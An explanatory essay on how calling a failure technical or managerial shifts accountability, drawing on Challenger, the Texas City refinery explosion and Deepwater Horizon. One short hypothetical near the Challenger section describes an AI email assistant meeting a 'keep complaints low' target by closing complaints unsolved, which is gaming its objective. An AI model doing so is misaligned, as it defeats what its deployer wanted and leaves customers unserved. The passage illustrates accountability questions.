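# How classifying a risk as technical or managerial changes who is held accountable

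## What it means to call a risk technical or managerial

When something goes badly wrong inside an organisation, investigators can usually trace the failure to a broken part, a software bug or an operator's mistake, or they can trace it to whoever set the budget, the schedule and the checks. Often both explanations are true, but the choice affects whether engineers are asked to design a better part or a manager is asked to justify a decision about money. Regulators, courts and employers then act on whichever explanation they have adopted. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a useful example because investigators took testimony about nearly every hour of the decision to launch.

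### The night before the launch

Two solid rocket boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. During the launch, hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand motor, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. All seven people aboard died.

Thiokol's engineers had started worrying the previous afternoon, when they heard forecasts of temperatures as low as 18°F (about −8°C). Cold stiffens rubber, and Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening the engineers put their case by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F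 (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

The June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened next. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation against launching appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they couldn't get anybody to listen. Then, by Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. Thiokol rejoined the call, recommended launching, and faxed a signed page confirming the recommendation. The launch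 director and three other senior NASA officials told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

Lund ran Thiokol's engineering, so Mason was asking him to reconsider the same evidence as a manager. A lot of soot had got past the seals on the flight at 53°F, but some had also got past them on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted on the call that he couldn't quantify his concern. The engineers could show that the risk had gone up a great deal, but not that the seals would fail. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer in the room, told The Public's Radio forty years later that nobody could have proved that.

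### Two accounts of one joint

The technical account of Challenger starts with a 1977 pressure test in which the motor joint opened instead of tightening, and both O-rings leaked. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's own history of the Marshall center, describes the dispute that followed. Thiokol, which supplied the motor, blamed the leaks on the test, which had pressurised the same hardware twenty times. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, wanted a redesign and warned in January 1978 of "catastrophic failure". Managers kept the design, mainly because the full-scale motor firings kept succeeding. The chapter concludes that Marshall's people had studied the joint, sincerely believed it safe, and so could not have prevented an accident they did not predict. In this account, Challenger was an engineering misjudgement, the remedy is a better joint, and the designers and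 Thiokol are accountable. The chapter relies heavily on testimony from people the commission had criticised, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Ray and Miller memos it quotes.

The managerial account involves the same joint and the same effect of cold on its rubber, but it explains the accident by managers' decisions. NASA had rated the O-rings "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no back-up and that their failure could kill the crew. After the O-rings eroded badly in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row without the knowledge of the officials above him who ran the programme. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to please a major customer. On this account, Mason, Lund, Mulloy and their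 superiors are accountable.

Later investigators can also extend a managerial account to people higher up than those it first held responsible. In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the commission's evidence and disagreed with it about the underlying cause. The committee blamed "poor technical decision-making" over several years by top people at NASA and its contractors. It did not consider poor communication the main problem, because all levels of shuttle management had received information about the flawed joint. It also found that the push for 24 flights a year had put pressure on the whole agency, and that Congress and the White House had helped create that pressure.

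The choice between a technical and a managerial explanation also had financial consequences, because Thiokol would have to pay for a defect, while NASA might well have to pay for a bad launch decision. *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, sets out NASA's options. If NASA could show that the joint had not met its specification, it could cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million and refuse any profit on the redesign. It also considered making Thiokol replace the hardware lost in the accident. But NASA's lawyers expected that Thiokol might point to NASA's own conduct in accepting the design, flying the motor outside its temperature limits, and pressuring a contractor with whom it was negotiating another production contract.

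No court ever chose between them. In February 1987 Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million of its fee, on condition that NASA would not formally find it responsible or liable. Thiokol also did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work at no profit. Even so, the restructured contract raised its maximum fee from $84.4 million to $86 million.

Boisjoly wrote in *Accountability* that everyone involved in the launch decision at Thiokol and Marshall had moved to another post or retired without penalty. He was not a neutral source, since he was suing both Thiokol and NASA at the time. Thiokol at first demoted Allan McDonald, the manager who told the commission about the engineers' objections, and reversed the demotion only after members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts.

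### The terms

Calling a risk technical means attributing failure to a fault in equipment or software, or to an operator's act, and leaving specialists to fix it. Calling it managerial means attributing failure to decisions about money, priorities, staffing or controls, and expecting the people with authority over those decisions to answer for them. Blaming a pilot or a technician is therefore technical, even though it blames a person, because it doesn't hold whoever trained the pilot or bought the aircraft accountable.

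Responsibility, accountability and liability are easily confused. Responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson uses the word in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is accountability that the law enforces through damages, fines, bans or criminal penalties. Mason clearly contributed to the launch. He had to explain himself to a commission, but it had no power to punish him, so even his accountability was limited.

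Liability can fall on a company, which pays a fine from its own money, or on a named person, who may lose savings, a career or liberty. Thompson accepts penalising organisations but objects to penalising only them, because then every member is equally to blame or every member is excused, whatever each of them did. A duty is also separate from a penalty, because a rule can place a duty on a firm or on a named person inside it, and there may still be no penalty for either after a failure.

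### Five ways to give a classification force

Rule-makers have five main ways to decide in advance who will be held accountable. The simplest is to name a duty-holder, the person or organisation that has the obligation under the rule. When NASA ordered the redesign in May 1986, it relied on a clause in Thiokol's contract about correcting defects. This kind of duty fits a technical classification because the clause covers faulty hardware, not who approved a launch.

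Another device is to require a management system, a documented set of procedures, roles and checks for controlling a hazard. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was one, with four levels that ran from contractors vouching for their own parts up to a conference chaired by the head of space flight. American regulators required a similar system at refineries such as BP's at Texas City, which exploded in 2005. When such a system exists, an investigator can ask who ran it and whether they followed it, which directs the inquiry towards managers. But an organization can follow its system and still have a disaster. The House committee found that NASA had conducted Challenger's readiness review in accordance with established procedure.

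Certification adds a signed statement from a named person that controls exist or that a rule has been met. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed for Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986, and he and Mulloy signed a further endorsement on 15 January. Neither document mentioned the O-ring problems. The signatures gave the commission two names, but whether certification reveals a problem before an accident depends on what the signatory must vouch for.

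Rules can also require disclosure. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about certain things if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. Within NASA, project managers had to report critical problems to the programme's managers. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, told the commission that the booster project had decided erosion of the O-rings was not an "anomaly". That decision removed the duty to report it, so nobody logged it as an anomaly or produced the reports that would have tracked it from flight to flight.

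The last device is to name an individual before anything goes wrong. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, and Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that courts have consistently treated the pilot's authority as settling who is liable. This device is better than any other at identifying someone to blame, but that may not be the right person, especially when a computer is doing most of the flying.

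### Where blame settles

These devices work after people have agreed on what kind of problem they face, and four writers have tried to explain how people reach that agreement. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drink-driving in America, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield asked why the public blamed road deaths on drunken drivers and not also on car design or the lack of other ways to get home. He answered that some groups "own" a public problem, meaning that they have the authority to define it and others defer to them. He also separated causal responsibility, a claim about what brought the problem about, from political responsibility, a claim about who must do something. Marshall owned the Challenger problem in this sense for a few days in February 1986. One of its managers omitted the engineers' objections when telling the first public hearing that Thiokol had recommended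 launching, and the commission moved on. Marshall lost that ownership when McDonald spoke up from the back of a closed hearing. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, then dipped a piece of O-ring in ice water in front of the press. *Power to Explore*, which contains NASA's chapter on the accident, credits that demonstration with helping reporters "move easily from technical causation to managerial responsibility".

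In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted explanations of harm by whether someone acted on purpose and whether that person meant the result. In an accident, such as a hurricane, nobody acts on purpose or intends the harm. In an intentional story, someone acts deliberately to cause it. In an inadvertent story, people act deliberately but cause harm they did not intend, through carelessness or ignorance. In a mechanical story, the harm comes from something with no will of its own that carries out a human design. Stone argued that people fight over which story to tell because each one implies who should be stopped, made to pay or put in charge of the repair. Those with something to lose argue that the harm was an accident, while their critics argue that it was intended or resulted from neglect. Marshall's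 version of Challenger is close to an accident story, and the commission's is a story of neglect.

Attributing a failure to neglect still requires identifying who was neglectful, which can be hard in a large organisation. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for it. He rejected the common solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. His later article suggests describing the failure more narrowly. For an oil spill, this means looking for whoever failed to take the usual precautions at the well, because nobody in particular caused the harm as a whole. In the Challenger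 case, Mulloy waived the launch constraint, though nobody in particular destroyed the shuttle.

If that also fails, Thompson would appoint overseers in advance to watch for structural defects, so that someone can be held accountable next time. Other philosophers think he gave up too early on finding individuals responsible. Braham and van Hees argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that conclusions about shortfalls in individual responsibility are "too quick" and come largely from the method used to reach them.

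Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that he or she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation instead of the person. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank and managers had let a clogging problem continue for weeks.

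Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned much further down that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its manufacturer was blamed, partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity. She also writes more about public perception than about law.

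In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight 447, overturning a lower court's 2023 acquittal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the official crash report focused on the crew, while prosecutors focused on poor training and the companies' failure to follow up on earlier sensor faults. The president of the victims' association said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. It took seventeen years to hold the companies responsible, and each was fined €225,000, which is the legal maximum but equals only a few minutes of revenue. Both companies are appealing, and Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the investigating judges, who dismissed the case in 2019.

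### Most failures are both

A fair objection to classifying failures as technical or managerial is that most are both, so the choice may be arbitrary. Elish herself says that accidents in complex systems have many causes and that pointing to one error usually overstates its role. Boisjoly told the commission that managers have every right to take an engineer's advice and then decide. Lund and Mason remembered the caucus as a calm discussion in which people read the facts differently, so somebody had to make a judgement call, and that made it a management decision. The House committee's verdict of poor *technical* decision-making by *top* personnel fits either category.

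Institutions have to classify risks as technical or managerial even when the causes are tangled. When NASA ordered the new joint, it could issue a technical directive, which treated the old design as Thiokol's defect, or a change order, which would have treated the redesign as new work and paid Thiokol a profit on it. It had no option that combined the two. Similarly, a prosecutor has to name defendants, and a commission has to decide whom to call. Gusfield's distinction helps here, since an investigator can accept that the causes can't be separated and still ask who had the authority to act. This seems right, but if the classification is partly a choice, people with a stake in it will try to make that choice themselves, or will pay to leave it unmade, as NASA and Thiokol did.

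### When the part that fails is an AI system

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The developer is the firm that trains the model. The deployer is the firm that uses an AI system in its own operations, whether or not it trained the model.

Suppose a furniture shop (the deployer) rents a model from an AI company (the developer) to answer customers' emails, with instructions to keep the number of open complaints low. The system empties the queue by closing complaints without solving them, and customers are furious. The two companies can call this failure technical or managerial, a choice similar to the one Amazon had after an outage that involved an AI agent. The technical explanation is that the model has a flaw, which the AI company's engineers should train out. The managerial explanation is that somebody at the shop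 picked that target, gave the system the power to close complaints, and asked no one to read a sample of its replies.

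## Process safety and the Texas City refinery explosion

Long before AI companies did, oil refineries and chemical plants faced the same choice as the furniture shop between a technical and a managerial explanation. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States gradually gave the managerial explanation some legal force. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The aftermath showed how much the legal change affected who was held accountable.

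### Two kinds of safety

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials, while personal safety means preventing slips, falls, cuts and traffic accidents. Minor injuries are common enough that a company can count them to see whether it is improving, but process accidents are too rare for that. A refinery can run for years with a thinning pipe and a broken alarm before anyone gets hurt.

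The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the fullest public investigation of the accident, shows that injury rates and equipment leaks at Texas City moved in opposite directions. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Yet leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2004 the refinery also recorded 48,000 observations of how people did their jobs, under a programme that rarely covered equipment or managers' actions.

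Trevor Kletz, a British authority on chemical accidents, said, "The lost time rate is not a measure of process safety." Specialists therefore recommend measuring other things, such as how many instruments technicians test on time and how often a tank goes above its safe level.

### From plant design to the employer's duty

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Workers had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which gave way. The official inquiry found that nobody had designed the pipe properly. The post of works engineer was vacant, and no one left on the site was qualified to spot the danger. The technical failure therefore resulted from a gap in staffing.

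Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law two months later, though Parliament had been working on it before the explosion. Older laws had mostly specified which machines factories had to fence. The new Act required every employer to protect its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking precautions unless their cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. This duty falls on the firm, but Section 37 extends liability to individuals. If a company commits an offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that person's neglect, the officer is guilty too. A prosecutor has to prove the company's offence first, but neglect is much easier to prove than consent.

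In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed several thousand people. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea and 167 people died, after a night crew started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Scottish prosecutors charged nobody. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a document that sets out what could go badly wrong, how the operator controls those hazards and why a regulator should believe it. Britain made safety cases compulsory in 1992, and an operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its case.

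Prompted by Bhopal and by a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a Phillips plant near Houston, the US Congress ordered two agencies in 1990 to write rules to prevent chemical disasters. One was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers. Its Process Safety Management standard took effect in May 1992.

### What the American standard demands

The standard applies to processes that hold more than a set amount of a dangerous substance, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. It places its duties on "the employer" and names no individual. Employers don't need a regulator's approval before they start up, so an inspector may see the paperwork only after an accident. Employers must have a management system with about a dozen elements, three of which matter most for Texas City.

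The first is hazard analysis. A team goes through the process section by section and asks what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or the pressure rose, and what would prevent harm. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and repeat the analysis at least every five years. In 1993, 1998 and 2003, teams at Texas City analysed the unit that later exploded, but they never identified the overflow that caused the disaster. In a separate review, the reviewers decided that nobody could plausibly overfill the tower, because it had a level gauge and an alarm. But no one then listed these as critical to safety, so they got no priority for maintenance.

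The mechanical integrity requirements also oblige the employer to write procedures for maintaining equipment, test it and correct defects. Technicians told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that there were no written procedures for testing the unit's instruments. The refinery's computer system also let staff close a repair order when nobody had done the repair.

The most surprising gap in the standard is in its management of change element, which leaves out budgets, staffing and reorganisations. Before altering chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, an employer must record the reason, consider the effect on safety and get the change authorised. An engineer therefore needs a safety review to install a different kind of pump, but an executive can cut costs by a quarter without one. The standard requires the firm to run a management system but doesn't cover the management decisions most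 likely to leave that system short of money. BP's own policy at Texas City also covered changes in staffing, but managers did not apply it to budget cuts.

The employer must also certify every three years that it has checked its own compliance. In 2004, BP's auditors noted that many relief valves had no calculations showing they were the right size, and that people at the refinery had known this for about ten years.

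### How the tower overflowed

The 170-foot tower separated a liquid called raffinate into a light part, which rose as vapour, and a heavy part, which drained from the bottom. The liquid normally stayed near the base, so the level gauge covered only a five-foot span and could not measure levels above nine feet.

In March 2005 the unit was coming back from a month of maintenance. Supervisors knew the gauge needed repair but decided there was too little time to fix it before the start-up. Technicians had begun testing the alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting. He then initialled the form to record that the tests were complete.

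During the night of 22 March, operators filled the tower to about 13 feet, above the top of the gauge. Crews often overfilled it because a low level could cut the flow to the furnace and shut the unit down. One alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but a second, independent alarm never sounded. The operator in charge stopped the start-up at that point, left early and gave the next shift few details. Their only written guide was a single line in the logbook.

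Shift directors left a meeting that morning understanding that the unit would not start, because the storage tanks seemed to be full. Nobody told the crew, and their supervisor ordered the start-up. At 9:51 a.m. they began pumping in more raffinate. The operator at the control board had shut the valve that drained the tower because he believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage. He was also running two other units, and his screen did not show the flow into the tower beside the flow out. The one supervisor who knew the unit well left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and no one with experience replaced him.

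For more than three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and virtually none came out. The gauge estimated the liquid's level from its density, but technicians had set the wrong density. Once liquid completely covered the gauge, the reading gradually fell as the furnace warmed the tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later calculated the true levels.

| Time | Level on the operators' screen | Actual level |
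|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 12:41 p.m. the operators noticed the pressure rising and thought the tower was overheating, as it had in earlier start-ups. They vented some gas, turned down the furnace and opened the drain valve. But the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in, so the contents expanded faster than they drained. At 1:14 p.m. raffinate spilled over the top into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in that pipe forced the valves open for six minutes.

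Nearly 52,000 gallons of liquid flowed towards a drum with a tall chimney open to the air. The drum couldn't hold it all, and liquid shot out of the chimney, fell to the ground and evaporated. An idling diesel pickup probably ignited the vapour at 1:20 p.m. All 15 people who died were contractors who weren't needed for the start-up. They were in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

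### BP's account

BP released an interim report in May 2005. Ross Pillari, who headed its American refining company, told reporters that the root causes included poor leadership by the unit's managers and the failure of hourly workers to follow written procedures. Petroleum News quoted him as saying, "We cannot ignore these failures." BP also faulted the operators for not sounding the evacuation alarm. Discipline would range from warnings to dismissal. Gary Beevers, a regional director of the steelworkers' union, replied that blaming workers would not make the refinery's conditions safe (Cordeiro and Resnick-Ault, 2005).

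This explanation was mainly technical. Even the managers BP criticised worked on the unit and had no control over the refinery's budget. Yet the interim report's four critical factors also included the position of the trailers and the design of the chimney, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), and no operator had chosen either. BP's final report, in December 2005, identified several root causes in the company's systems. BP still held that its staff's failure to follow procedures was critical, as EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported.

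BP was right that the crew broke the rules. Under the written procedure, they were supposed to let the drain valve work automatically and heat the tower by no more than 50°F an hour, but the rate reached 73°F an hour. However, crews had departed from the written procedures in most of the 19 start-ups of the previous five years, and in six of those the temperature had climbed by more than 150°F an hour. The refinery's computers recorded all this, but managers never reviewed it. The criticism about the alarm looks unfair. The operators learned of the overflow by radio only moments before the explosion, and the control records support their claim that they used the time to cut the fuel to the furnace.

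### The managerial account

Two investigations published in early 2007 examined much more senior levels of the company. BP commissioned the first from an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion. It found serious weaknesses at every refinery, which makes it hard to blame the Texas City explosion on one careless crew. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reported that the panel also found a lack of "effective process safety leadership" at the top of BP.

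The second investigation was by the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that can investigate and recommend but can't punish anyone. In March 2007, its members voted 5–0 to approve a report that found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007).

Much of its evidence was about cost-cutting. Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP, cut maintenance throughout the 1990s. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting costs by a further 25%, and Texas City came close to meeting it. A study BP ordered in 2002 attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. Late in 2004, after three fatal accidents or major fires in a year, executives asked for another 25% off the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the money back.

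In 1992, OSHA cited the refinery for an unsafe chimney similar to the one that released the liquid, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco replaced the unit's drum and chimney in 1997 with much the same equipment. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the chimney to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but their managers chose a cheaper option.

A BP assessment had recommended a second operator at the control board for every start-up of the unit, but only one board operator was on duty on 23 March. The operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had also cut the refinery's central training department from 28 people to eight.

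In July 2004 the refinery's leaders told John Manzoni, who ran BP's refining and marketing business worldwide, that they would save capital by relying where possible on people rather than new hardware. People would then have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". BP's managers had therefore accepted in writing a greater risk of the kind of mistake for which the company later dismissed workers.

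Injury statistics helped to hide the danger. Cutting costs accounted for 50% of the refinery's bonus scheme and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the scheme measured safety only by the injury rate, in which BP counted a death as one injury. In 2003 managers dropped the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula, and the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager pointed to the bonus change as a cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

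Good news also reached senior executives more easily than bad news. A report on 2004 to BP's chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety but left out that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City. No member of BP's board was responsible for checking how the company prevented major accidents. At the refinery, a business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever", and that executives had raised their bonuses.

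The argument about budgets has a weakness. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, and an industry comparison showed the refinery spending more than others of similar size and complexity. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board responds that much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. That seems fair, since repairing equipment after it fails usually costs more than maintaining it. But it means the charge against BP's executives is about what they spent money on as well as how much they spent.

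### Who paid

BP fired six refinery workers. It then asked a team of executives and lawyers to examine the managers above them. Their report was confidential until a Texas judge, Susan Criss, ruled in April 2007 that it shouldn't be. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the team placed four men in the highest of four tiers of accountability:

- Willie Willis, who managed the part of the refinery that included the unit
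- Don Parus, the refinery's manager
- Pat Gower, who oversaw BP's American refineries
- Mike Hoffman, a vice president for refining and marketing

The team recommended that BP end their employment "on fair and just terms". It put Manzoni in the second tier and did not recommend removing him, although it found that he had "failed to implement his duties" (The Washington Times, 2007). The team also agreed entirely with the six dismissals.

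Parus's position in the top tier is debatable. He commissioned a frank survey of the refinery's safety culture and fought for a bigger budget. But he responded to the deaths of 2004 mainly by enforcing rules on workers, and he was the manager who told supervisors about their record safety performance. Manzoni had heard about the deaths and the ageing equipment from Parus and his colleagues, and had more power to act. It is hard to see why he was less accountable, unless accountability depends on how close someone works to the accident.

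No regulator or court penalised any BP executive over the explosion, and prosecutors didn't charge any individuals. Manzoni left later in 2007 to run Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company. Lord Browne, BP's chief executive, had resigned that May over a court case about his private life.

BP itself paid large penalties and compensation. OSHA found 301 violations that it considered wilful and fined the company $21 million, the agency's largest penalty up to then but only about 2% of the refinery's 2004 profit. Over the previous twenty years, in which at least ten people died at the site, OSHA had collected just $77,860 from it. BP's American refining company later pleaded guilty to a crime under the Clean Air Act and paid a $50 million fine. In 2010 it agreed to pay a further $50.6 million for not fixing hazards as it had promised OSHA in 2005. The largest cost was compensation for victims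 and their families, for which BP had set aside about $1.6 billion by 2007.

All these penalties fell on the firm, which holds the duty under the American standard. The law behind the standard has no equivalent of section 37, so nobody had to decide whether an executive's neglect had contributed to BP's offences.

### If the system is to blame, is anyone?

An explanation that finds fault at every level of a company may leave nobody accountable. The Chemical Safety Board identified BP's people by job title and recommended no punishments. It treated the supervisor who initialled alarm tests that had not been done as an example of a "check the box" mentality, though he had also signed a false record. Senior managers could spread the blame even more widely, because Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the explosion and most could say that the decline had begun under someone else.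 Consultants who surveyed the refinery weeks before the disaster found staff well aware that managers could put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote *Failure to Learn* (2008) about Texas City, is one of the best-known defenders of organisational explanations. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew on two of his arguments. The first is that the technical causes of disasters vary a lot, while the organisational failures are often similar, so other companies can learn more about prevention from the organisational ones. The second is that leaders create a company's culture through what they pay attention to, measure and fund. If this is right, blaming the culture doesn't excuse everyone, because particular people chose the bonus formula and the budget.

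In 1999, BP ordered its refineries to cut costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. This supports Hopkins, because it shows that the managers who obeyed had at least some choice.

There is also a practical reason to be lenient with operators. The psychologist James Reason argues that companies should punish only reckless or similarly serious misconduct, because people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes. Texas City's business plan for 2005 stated that the site was not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". Reason's argument is a much weaker reason for leniency toward executives who had already received the reports, because it is about getting honest reports from the people who see the hazards.

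Hopkins and Reason tell investigators to look further up the company. But a judge or an employer needs a specific standard for what each executive should have done with the information he had, and neither of the 2007 investigations offered one.

### American rules since 2025

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also regulates many of the same plants through its Risk Management Program, which protects people who live nearby. The program's rules have changed with almost every administration. The agency added requirements in 2017, removed or weakened many of them in 2019, and restored much of what it had removed in March 2024. A year later it announced it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to cut the rule back (*Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*, EPA, 2026).

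The proposal would change, among other things, the duty of some plants to study whether they could use safer technology, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). That duty requires companies to consider the kind of question BP faced when its engineers suggested a flare. EPA estimates published by the Office of Management and Budget show the changes saving companies roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal in August 2026.

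The EPA wants to avoid duplicating OSHA's standard, which is reasonable. It also wants to drop requirements that lack specific data showing they reduce accidents. This second reason is weaker, because the 2024 rule was a year old when the agency began to reconsider it, and disasters are so rare that even a good rule's effect would take many years to appear in the statistics. BP's managers also relied on the numbers they had, which gave little information about the risk of an explosion.

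President Trump's administration has also tried to abolish the Chemical Safety Board. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* that it did so before a chemical tank failed in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026. The board was investigating accidents in West Virginia when the administration sought to close it, according to The Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

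Closing the Chemical Safety Board would save little money and would remove the investigator that did most to establish that management failures caused the Texas City explosion. BP set up the Baker Panel only because the board had urged it to in August 2005. Without the board, the public would have depended largely on BP's reports, on OSHA, which had also missed the danger, and on whatever documents the victims' lawyers could obtain in court.

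## Who was prosecuted after two disasters of 2010

American prosecutors charged no individuals after Texas City, but they did after two disasters in April 2010. On 5 April an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, blew up and killed 11 men. Official investigators blamed management for both disasters. The presidential commission on the oil spill thought that better management by BP and its contractors would almost certainly have prevented the blowout, and federal mine investigators traced the mine explosion to the policies of its owner, Massey Energy. Yet prosecutors convicted Massey's chief executive, while the only BP employees they charged over the deaths were two supervisors on the rig.

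### Two supervisors and a pressure test

BP hired the rig and most of its crew from Transocean. BP's engineers designed the well and mostly worked on shore. The top BP employees aboard were two "well site leaders", Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, who directed the drilling in alternating 12-hour shifts. Both had more than thirty years in the industry, though Kaluza normally worked on another rig.

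On 20 April the crew was sealing the well with cement so that another vessel could return later for the oil. To check the cement, they ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure in the well and watching it. If the pressure rises again or fluid flows out, oil and gas may be getting in. The readings were abnormal. According to the indictment, which Judge Higginbotham (2015) quotes in *United States of America v. Robert Kaluza; Donald Vidrine*, the two men accepted a "nonsensical explanation" for the readings, did not phone the engineers on shore during the test, and declared it a success. The well blew out within hours.

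BP pleaded guilty to 14 crimes, including 11 counts of felony manslaughter, and agreed to pay $4 billion, a record at the time. It also accepted five years' probation and outside monitors for process safety and ethics. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty* (2013), the company admitted that its two well site leaders had negligently caused the deaths. BP and the prosecutors had therefore settled on a technical explanation, which covered what two men did with one test but left out whoever had designed the well and set its budget.

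When the Justice Department unsealed 23 counts against Kaluza and Vidrine in November 2012, it said, "While the company is guilty, individuals committed these crimes." According to the Associated Press, their lawyers replied that the government was making the two men scapegoats. This partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but BP's manual made well site leaders accountable for carrying out the drilling safely, and they had the authority to stop and ask for help.

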